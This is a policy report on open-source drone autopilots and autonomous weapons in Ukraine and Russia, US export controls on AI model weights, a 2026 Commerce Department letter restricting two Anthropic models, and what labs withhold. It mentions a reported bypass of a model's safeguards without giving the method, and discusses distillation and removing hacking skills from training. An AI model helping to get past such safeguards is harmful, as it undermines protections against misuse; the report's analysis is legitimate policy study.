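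The code of conduct applies only to developers and does not bind users. Amanda Brock, head of the industry group OpenUK, told Hamill that open-source licences do not restrict who uses the software or why, leaving those decisions to lawmakers. Open Robotics, which maintains widely used robot software, has pledged not to weaponise robots, but conceded in a statement on Robohub that its permissive licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to stop others from doing so.

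A hardware company has more control because it can turn customers away. Holybro's *Code of Conduct* bans the sale of its autopilot boards and other products for use in weapons, and bans all sales to Russia. Buyers can lie or use a middleman, but they still need someone to supply each new board.

PX4, by contrast, requires that code contributions add no constraints beyond those in its licence, so contributors cannot attach a ban on weapons. In July 2026 its foundation went further and hosted a two-day event on a military version of MAVLink, the open message format that drones and ground stations use to communicate. The Dronecode Foundation (2026) reports that teams from 14 companies completed seven working integrations.

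ArduPilot's rule deprives armies of free help from the people who know the code best. But that help was easy to replace in Ukraine, where programmers on both sides could read the code themselves.

### Autonomous weapons in 2026

An ordinary autopilot can follow a route but cannot recognise a tank. Armies have added that ability separately, often by combining open software with their own data.

Russia's V2U drone is probably a fully autonomous weapon, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Drones that Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means for an operator to control them. They had a commercial Nvidia computer and reportedly ran YOLOv5, an openly published neural network for detecting objects in images. Russia's developers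 would still have had to train it on suitable pictures and fit it into a working weapon.

The evidence that V2Us cooperate is weaker. In one reported incident in May 2025, seven of them left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July still had modems, so an operator may have been involved. Bondar suggests that the drones identify one another by markings on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

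Closed state programmes have not always done better. Kronshtadt, a Russian company that depends on government contracts, has promoted swarm control since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used it in combat. The Molniya drone, which began as a volunteers' garage project, has been much more successful. Its guidance software follows an object the operator selects, without identifying it. Early versions reportedly cost about $300, compared with around $50,000 for Russia's Lancet drone. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

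Autonomy has since spread to longer-range attacks. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes other long-range Russian drones that carry cameras and stay connected to a human operator through mesh networks, in which each radio can relay signals for the others. It is unclear how much of these drones' software came from open projects.

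On the Ukrainian side, the clearest link between open and closed work is Auterion, which PX4's creator, Lorenz Meier, now runs. It began by providing open-source drone software and later turned to defence (DroneLife, 2025). The first version of its Skynode flight computer came with its own edition of PX4, according to the Dronecode Foundation. On top of this, Auterion sells guidance software for strike drones and Nemyx, a program that coordinates several drones.

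In January 2026 Auterion demonstrated one operator using three FPV drones to hit three targets. DroneXL (2026) reported that the operator assigns the targets and authorises the attack. In July the company began delivering kits for 50,000 Ukrainian strike drones. Auterion (2026) advertised the kits as providing guidance for the last part of the flight and "a software path to swarming", so most of these drones were not yet operating as a swarm.

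Ukraine also flies drones in groups to deliver supplies. An operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes for several drones so that they do not collide, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). The drones fly without satellite navigation until the operator takes over for the last few minutes. One battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. The drones may not count as a swarm under the Munitions List, because the ministry describes a central system that plans the routes, not drones that adapt to one another.

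### Racing drones and a swarm in a bamboo forest

University researchers have published flight systems that are faster or better coordinated than a standard autopilot. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2023), by Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, most of them at the University of Zurich, describes a racing drone called Swift. Swift estimates its position from a camera and inertial sensors, and corrects the estimate whenever it sees a race gate. A small neural network then chooses the thrust and turn rates, and Betaflight carries out these commands. The researchers trained the network by trial and error in simulation, then used recordings from real flights to make the simulator more accurate.

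Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots and recorded the fastest time by about half a second. The researchers released pseudocode, a readable outline of the program, but withheld the full source code to guard against misuse. Even with the code, a military user would have had a drone trained for one course, with gates in known positions and familiar lighting. They would still have needed a way to navigate unfamiliar places, recognise targets and carry a useful load.

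A team at Delft University of Technology developed the ability even though the Zurich code was withheld. In April 2025 the team won an autonomous race in Abu Dhabi, and its drone then beat three human former champions in a knockout contest. The drone used a single camera and a neural network that controlled the motors directly. The Delft researchers had worked on racing drones for years and had already published much of their method, so they may have had little need for Zurich's code. The drone flew a marked course, and no one tried to stop it.

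The closest real counterpart to the Ohio group's forest project comes from Zhejiang University in China. In *Swarm of micro flying robots in the wild*, published in *Science Robotics* in 2022, Xin Zhou and colleagues flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest without satellite navigation or a central computer. Each drone planned its own route and timing within milliseconds and broadcast its plan so that the others could avoid colliding with it.

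The Zhejiang group released its planning code, so a military user could start with much more than an outline. But the drones were too small to carry much, and they shared their plans by radio, which an enemy can jam. The experiment also did not involve finding targets or surviving attacks. American export law could not have stopped a Chinese university from publishing its own code.

### How much the software mattered

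Ukrainian engineers used open computer vision software to build prototypes faster and more cheaply, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report based on dozens of interviews. Jamming soon made many standard products inadequate. The KSE Institute (2025), a research group in Kyiv, describes a shift since 2022 from off-the-shelf parts to Ukraine's own communications, navigation and autonomy systems, some of which still build on open platforms.

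Guidance software seems to have made a large difference. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, and cut some training to between half an hour and a day. The report relied on interviews with officials and manufacturers, who had reasons to praise the technology, and not on a controlled trial. The improvement came from specialised modules, which Ukrainian companies train on battlefield footage and encrypt. CSIS found that an enemy could copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encrypted software took much longer to reproduce.

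The scarce software in Ukraine was therefore mostly unpublished. Basic flight control software was free to everyone, so it gave neither army a lasting advantage.

Other shortages were harder to overcome:

- **Parts:** Ukraine depends on magnets made with Chinese rare earth elements, and RUSI (2025), a British defence think tank, reports that China is limiting or closely scrutinising its access to them. Russia depends on foreign chips. American companies made 57 percent of the processors among the AI-related components that Bondar traced in Russian uncrewed systems.
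- **Production:** Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024. In 2026 it allocated around €30 billion to buy nine million, Kryzhanivska reports. Copying an autopilot nine million times costs almost nothing by comparison.
- **Training:** Bondar considers this the decisive factor in turning new systems into combat power. Volunteer schools in Russia trained thousands of people and passed their experience back to engineers, and the army later copied their methods.

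This evidence comes from two states at war, and applies less well to insurgents and criminals. A small group is less able to write its own flight software, so a free autopilot saves it more work than it saves a state. But the group can also buy a finished consumer drone with closed software, as both armies did. Open code mainly gives it more freedom to build or modify its own aircraft. Hamill worries that independent actors can now produce weapons that once required a state, but the airfield attack is a poor example of this because a state's security service carried it out.

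Publication also makes civilian drones safer, although the Russian army receives every safety fix too. ArduPilot tests proposed changes with simulated flights for each type of vehicle, and volunteers review the code before accepting it. Brock cites drones that carry blood between London hospitals as one benefit, and compares banning open-source software after a drone attack to banning knives after a stabbing. The comparison understates a drone's reach, but Brock is right that a ban would affect many people who have nothing to do with weapons.

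Withdrawing the code now would achieve little because copies are widespread. Even the US Naval Postgraduate School has a copy of ArduPilot. A service is much easier to cut off. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, disrupted Ukrainian crews who intercept Russian drones. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed, according to Kryzhanivska.

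## AI model weights: from a listed item to a letter

An AI model, like the tools of drone warfare, can reach its users as files that anyone can copy or as a service that the provider can switch off. The most important files are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a working model together with its code. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and lets customers send questions to the model. The US government has tried to control closed models twice. In 2025 it put weights on the Commerce Control List, and in 2026 it wrote to one company about who could use its models.

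### An entry for weights

The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office in January 2025. The rule mainly limited exports of AI chips, but it also created 4E091, the first entry for model weights on the Commerce Control List. The E means that the department classed weights as technology rather than software. The classification matters for foreign staff because the deemed export rule covers technology but not object code, which weights resemble.

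The entry covered closed models that had taken 10^26 or more operations, mostly additions and multiplications, to train. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the top speed of a leading AI chip in 2023, would need more than 3,000 years for that. Ten thousand such chips would need:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 10,000) = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

Real training takes longer because chips rarely run at full speed. Meta had reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, one of the biggest open-weight models of 2024. That was well below the threshold. The number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, since the same results can be achieved with less computing by using better methods.

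The entry exempted published weights, however powerful the model. It also exempted the weights of any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, because a foreign army denied the closed model could download the better open one. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

The department was concerned that the most advanced models could help people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that anyone who obtained the weights could copy them and send them anywhere. It accepted that open-weight models carried some of the same risks, but judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing them were greater for the time being, which left room for a later rule on open weights.

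The entry also covered models trained abroad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), closed weights came under the EAR if a foreign data centre had produced them with advanced chips that were also under the EAR. Fine-tuning or compressing the model did not change this. Companies based in a short list of allied countries could receive weights without a licence if they kept them in a secure facility outside China and other embargoed countries. A foreign developer could avoid all these conditions by publishing the weights.

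In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it eighteen months later, in the chip rule of 19 November 2026, and noted that nobody had ever enforced it. Commerce therefore had no list entry it was willing to use for weights when it decided in June 2026 to restrict two closed models.

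### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company would need a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the letter's text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement expressly included deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in California.

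This was an "is informed" letter, a notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one named company without a public rule. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security notes that they often come before a broader public restriction. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

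The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- **Section 744.22(b) of the EAR** lets the department require a licence for any item under the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act**, the 2018 law behind the EAR, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

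The first provision does not depend on a list entry, so dropping the entry for weights did not prevent its use. Its limit to certain countries was a bigger problem, because the letter applied worldwide and did not explain why a hospital in France, for example, needed a licence. The best defence of the worldwide scope is that a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a French hospital, and a company that cannot identify its users cannot rule this out.

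Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had to turn off both models for everyone. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Americans lost access too, although the letter did not cover them.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained controlled, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". Four days later he wrote that the "controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.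 Access returned on 1 July.

### Two accounts of the risk

A reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards prompted the letter, but the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side in public. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account: a partner that both sides trusted had demonstrated the bypass, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

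Anthropic called the bypass narrow and argued that perfect resistance to such methods is probably impossible. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could produce the same results, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It added that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

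Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it compared, so others could check. The government has not published its evaluation. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the worrying capability was unique to Anthropic or also present in models that remained available, including open-weight ones (the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). If Anthropic's comparison is right, the government's letter made very little capability unavailable. But the comparison covers only what the reported bypass revealed, and officials may have worried about what later bypasses would reveal.

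Some commentators suspected a political motive, since the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. The public record does not settle whether there was one, but the process behind the letter made it easier to suspect. The House members had asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice steps that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the letter and maintained that none had to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters.

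Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. To get its models back, it promised more pre-release access for government testers, quick reports of serious bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a shared industry standard. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary route for such cooperation. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not use the voluntary route.

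### Whether answering a question is an export

The letter's legal basis depends on what exactly Commerce was controlling. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities:

| What the control covers | Whose access needs a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle them | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Particular answers | Foreign users who receive controlled information | Someone has to classify each answer |
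| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | The user receives answers, not the model |

A control on weights fits the law best because the weights are the item itself. An engineer who can open or copy them receives everything needed to run the model. But it would not have affected Anthropic's customers, and Rozenshtein points out that it could have prevented the company's foreign researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government.

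The letter went much further and covered all use. To justify this for a foreign user inside the United States, Commerce would have to show that answering a prompt "releases" the model's technology. A release has to reveal that technology, and the bureau explained when it revised its definitions in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who asks Fable 5 to plan a holiday learns nothing about its weights or code.

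For a user abroad, Commerce would need to show that the model itself had left the country, but in this case only the model's reply was sent abroad. The bureau said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

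Commerce's strongest reply would be that access to a model is a slow form of release if someone can make a usable copy from enough of its answers. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model never contains the original weights but can acquire some of the original's abilities. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of distilling its models.

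*Harvard Law Review* answers with the object-code rule. Showing someone object code is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to something like the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat a release. The comparison works only inside the country, because sending object code abroad is still an export. Even so, distillation is a poor reason to stop every foreign user. It takes a very large number of questions, so a limit on bulk use would address it without cutting off someone who asks ten a day.

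The chip rule of November 2026 limits remote use in a less disputable way. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Because the licence applies to chips that physically cross a border, Commerce did not need to claim that renting computer time is an export.

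*Harvard Law Review* also suggests that section 734.7, the rule for published information, gave Anthropic a "plausible out". This argument looks weak because the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable 5 could not obtain its weights.

### Controlled information in an answer

Commerce might have had a firmer basis for controlling particular answers from a model. An answer plainly reaches the user, so calling it a "release" doesn't stretch the term, and both the EAR and the ITAR define controlled know-how by its content, regardless of who or what wrote it.

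The Law Reform Institute worked with a specialist in Munitions List classifications to test models from four leading American developers, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. Every model gave information that would probably count as ITAR technical data for at least one type of defence article. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around safeguards. They did not build anything to check the answers, so the tests are stronger evidence of a legal problem than of a military one.

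The company that runs the model is probably the exporter, since it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on intent, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model.

Many answers only repeat public information, which neither set of rules controls. But a model can also combine scattered facts into something that nobody has published. A reply to one person is not itself a publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question. (If the user then posts the answer on an open website, the EAR would normally treat it as published from then on. The ITAR position would be as unclear as it is for an engineer who posts missile drawings.)

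Suppose the Indian student in Ohio asks a closed model to debug the planner that the professor has kept for the start-up. The planner is for a light civilian drone, so the AI company probably needs no licence to answer. If the student asks for help with a controller that avoids hostile threats, the reply could be technical data, and the company may have exported it to India without knowing the student's nationality. A specialist can take hours to classify one document, but the company would have to classify each answer within seconds. It could instead refuse every question near a controlled subject, but those subjects include much of aerospace and advanced manufacturing.

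The *Just Security* article therefore recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive military subjects and looser ones elsewhere. It also points to a risk inside AI companies, whose foreign staff use unreleased models that may be more capable and have fewer safeguards. Companies can manage this risk more easily, because they know who their employees are and can log what they ask.

None of this justifies the letter of 12 June. It named two models, not a category of answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. A licence requirement for every output a model might produce also looks like a control on potential access, and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access was not a release.

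### The bill and the lawsuit

Congress has considered giving Commerce the power that the letter assumed. The U.S. House's *Remote Access Security Act* would let the department regulate a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network. The commerce secretary would first have to determine that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The department would have to keep certain committees informed but would not need their approval.

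The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. Two senators had introduced a companion bill the month before. At the end of June, Mayer Brown described the legislation as still pending.

Critics of the letter treat the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power now. The bill's Senate sponsors said that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have. The bureau's own cloud opinions are stronger evidence, since they show how it read its rules for years.

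Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main law behind economic sanctions.

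The emergency powers law bars the president from restricting "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers qualify. They may well, but the letter relied on the 2018 act, which has no such exemption. Legion's claim that access is not a release seems stronger. The act also exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies, so Legion has to show more than poor reasoning.

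Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. The government can now argue that there is nothing left to decide, much as Ron Fouchier's case in the Netherlands failed once he had his licence. Legion can reply that Commerce could send another letter at any time. If the court accepts the government's argument, it will leave open whether the first letter was legal.

### Whether weights are speech

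If Commerce required a licence to publish weights, a developer would almost certainly sue under the First Amendment. The nearest precedent is *Junger*, which protected source code as a way for programmers to exchange ideas, but weights differ from source code in relevant ways.

The strongest argument against protection is that weights do not communicate anything. A training process sets them, and a person who opens the file finds billions of numbers with no evident meaning. They are valuable because a computer can run them. If a court followed Rozenshtein's approach and found that the government was restricting this function rather than an idea, it would apply the lenient test from the draft card case.

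The strongest argument that the First Amendment protects weights starts from *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. That case concerned records of doctors' prescriptions, which, like weights, few people would read for their ideas. Researchers publish weights so that others can check their results and study how a model works, sometimes by examining the numbers directly. Requiring a licence to publish weights would also be a prior restraint. The letter of 12 June applied "until further notice", without the deadlines and court review that the Supreme Court required of film censors.

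The case for protecting weights as speech is strongest when a laboratory publishes them with a paper, because readers cannot fully test the paper's claims without them. It is weaker when a company offers downloads mainly to win customers. A court could avoid the question, as the judge in *Karn* did, by assuming that weights are speech and upholding the control anyway. The outcome might then depend on how much danger the government could prove, and its unpublished evaluation of Fable 5 would not help it much.

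### Open to everyone, closed to some

If Anthropic had posted the weights of Mythos 5 on a public website on the morning of 12 June, they would have counted as published under section 734.7 and so fallen outside the EAR. Lutnick's letter that afternoon could not have controlled them. The Chinese army could have run the model on its own computers, removed any safeguards and asked it anything. Anthropic instead kept the weights private, filtered the model's answers, stored customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse and could cut off any user. Because Anthropic had kept this control, the government could demand a licence for each foreign customer.

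The law therefore treats a release that nobody can reverse more leniently than one that a company can stop within hours. One reason is that a licence cannot keep from China what everyone already has. Open weights also let universities and small companies do research that they could not do through someone else's service, and the First Amendment protects publication more strongly than sales. These were reasonable grounds for exempting published weights in 2025, when the open models were fairly weak, but they are weaker when a model more capable than anything else available is first openly released, because a control would then still keep the model from an adversary.

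The asymmetry may be smaller in practice than in the regulations. If a company received a letter before publishing its weights, Commerce could argue that uploading them was itself an unlicensed export. The company could answer that section 734.7 does not require approval to publish unclassified technology. The company's reading fits the text better, but few managers would risk prosecution by relying on it. Commerce could also amend the section to keep some weights under control after publication, as it has done for certain encryption software and for files for 3D-printing guns.

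For most researchers the difference hardly matters. If the Ohio group trains a small neural network to plan paths through a forest, it can publish the weights freely. If it keeps the weights and lets selected foreign partners use the network over the internet, they stay under the EAR, but they would probably be EAR99 and need no licence for most countries unless an official wrote to the group to require one.

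Lutnick's letter required nothing of open-weight developers abroad, so it did not affect Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, one of the models that Anthropic found could match the reported results. A foreign company that lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could switch to a Chinese model and store the weights itself, so that a later letter from either government could not cut off its access. Just Security notes that the EAR allow Commerce to relax a control when foreigners can get something comparable elsewhere, but only for specific items and case by case. Even an American rule on published weights would do little to limit foreign access to such models, because a laboratory in Beijing could still put its own weights online.

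## What researchers and laboratories choose to withhold

The Ohio group could legally post everything about its forest controller: the paper, the code, the trained network and the flight logs. Where export law does not restrict publication, researchers and companies decide how much to release. Many now hold something back because they fear misuse or do not want to help a competitor.

### Between full release and silence

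A laboratory with a worrying result has several choices short of keeping it secret:

| Choice | What it protects | What it costs other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time for defenders to prepare, or a company's lead | They cannot check the result until the delay ends |
| Paper without code | The labour of turning a method into a working system | They have to rebuild the system, and a failed attempt may not show that the paper is wrong |
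| Code without trained weights | The training, which can cost millions | They need the data and the computing power to repeat it |
| Access for vetted users | The weights, and the ability to cut someone off | Only approved people can test the system |
| Removing dangerous material before training | A skill that the developer does not want to hand out | They get a working model but cannot study the missing skill |
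| Redaction | Particular facts in a public document | They can read the conclusions but not check all the evidence |

Withholding part of a project makes only that part harder to copy. The Zurich team withheld the source code of its racing drone, but a skilled group could still write its own program from the published method. Withholding weights protects more when training is expensive. Any robotics laboratory could train a network like the Ohio group's small path planner, so withholding its weights would mostly inconvenience honest readers.

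Withholding results can also make them subject to export controls, because the EAR exclude unpublished results only if the researchers intend to publish them. Delaying publication therefore keeps the exclusion, but a group that permanently withholds a sensitive controller out of caution might need a licence to show the code to its own foreign students.

### GPT-2 and the conference reviews

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, and the company worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. OpenAI published a paper and the smallest version, which had 124 million weights, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in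 November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

In August, two graduate students at Brown University released their own model the same size as GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI's staged release therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months. Outside researchers used the time to study how convincing GPT-2's text was and how to detect it. The lack of misuse is weak evidence that the staged release worked, because GPT-2 may not have been good enough to be worth misusing.

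Conferences also began to ask about harm. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work and sent some papers to ethics reviewers. The reviewers examined thirteen papers that were otherwise likely to be accepted, and the conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds. The next year it replaced the required statement with a checklist. Such reviews also cover privacy, consent and bias, and they can do little to keep a dangerous method secret, because authors often post their papers online before the conference decides on them.

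### What frontier laboratories no longer publish

In March 2023 OpenAI published much less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models. Its technical report omitted the model's size, architecture, training data, hardware and training method, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Google DeepMind had published freely for years, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on accounts from current and former staff, that the laboratory now held back strategic papers on generative AI for six months.

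Companies that publish a model's weights may still withhold how they made it. The Chinese developer Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 without describing its training data, computing or changes in architecture (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Other researchers can run and modify the model but cannot reproduce it.

Asking who could use the withheld information helps separate safety motives from commercial ones. A fraudster gains nothing from knowing how OpenAI arranged its chips, because only organizations with thousands of chips, mostly competitors and governments, could use a recipe for training a leading model. A working cyberattack, by contrast, is useful to many people who could never train a model. Secrecy about recipes therefore looks mainly commercial, unless the company also believes that faster progress by its competitors would be dangerous.

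### The redactions in METR's assessment

Anthropic gave roughly that reason in November 2026. It had let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examine internal data and documents to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI use accounted for most of the acceleration.

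According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other AI developers, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing their content. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert might have read it differently.

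Earlier redactions mattered less to readers. The public version of METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that none of this affected the conclusions.

A company can also leave evidence out of a public document without a visible redaction. Alongside its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave METR an unpublished document that included results from internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

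Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic to explain the November redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could also speed up other developers. White declined to give it to the committee and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

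It is difficult to tell whether Anthropic is withholding the method for commercial or safety reasons, because either would be a reason for secrecy. A method that doubles the speed of research is worth a great deal to a competitor, and Anthropic has also called for the whole industry to slow down. Its refusal to show the method to the parliamentary committee does not reveal which motive it has, since the committee can publish what it receives.

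The evidence against a third motive, hiding bad news, is better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a report from August, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from that review too, and the criticism still appeared.

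### Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to remove a dangerous skill from its model while still publishing the weights. The company had noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws with more training. Maier reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later stage of trial-and-error learning. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

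The company then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results from Moonshot's in-house test:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
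| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a far better hacking tool than K3. The skill probably survived because attacking code requires much of the same knowledge as repairing it.

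Moonshot's stated aim was only that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company said that the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own figures, the model would have passed DeepSeek's open model without the removal, but instead stayed behind it. The company argues that open models also help defenders, such as those who maintain old software that rarely gets a security review.

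The removal looks more like a safety decision than secrecy about training does, because Moonshot gave up some performance that security customers would have paid for. Moonshot may also have had a legal motive. AsiaOne reports that a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. Moonshot had probably begun the removal before then, since it affected two stages of training, but it may have expected the rules.

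The method also limits replication, because researchers can test the released weights but cannot repeat the comparison without the version that scored 90.5 percent. Moonshot cannot stop anyone from restoring the missing material through further training.

### Robot makers and military research

In October 2022 six robotics companies signed an open letter against weaponising general-purpose robots: Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese firm Unitree. They pledged not to weaponise their mobile robots or the software behind them, or help others do so, and to review customers' intended uses when possible. They did not object to the technology that governments already used for defence and policing.

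The pledge limits what the companies build, sell and support, but not what they publish. It binds only those that signed it. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia. The robot looked like one of Unitree's, although the company has denied selling to the military.

Robotics conferences have done less than the robot makers or the open-autopilot communities to discourage military use. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which sponsors the largest conferences, requires authors to report ethical approval for experiments on people and animals, but that rule would not cover an experiment with ten quadrotors in a forest.

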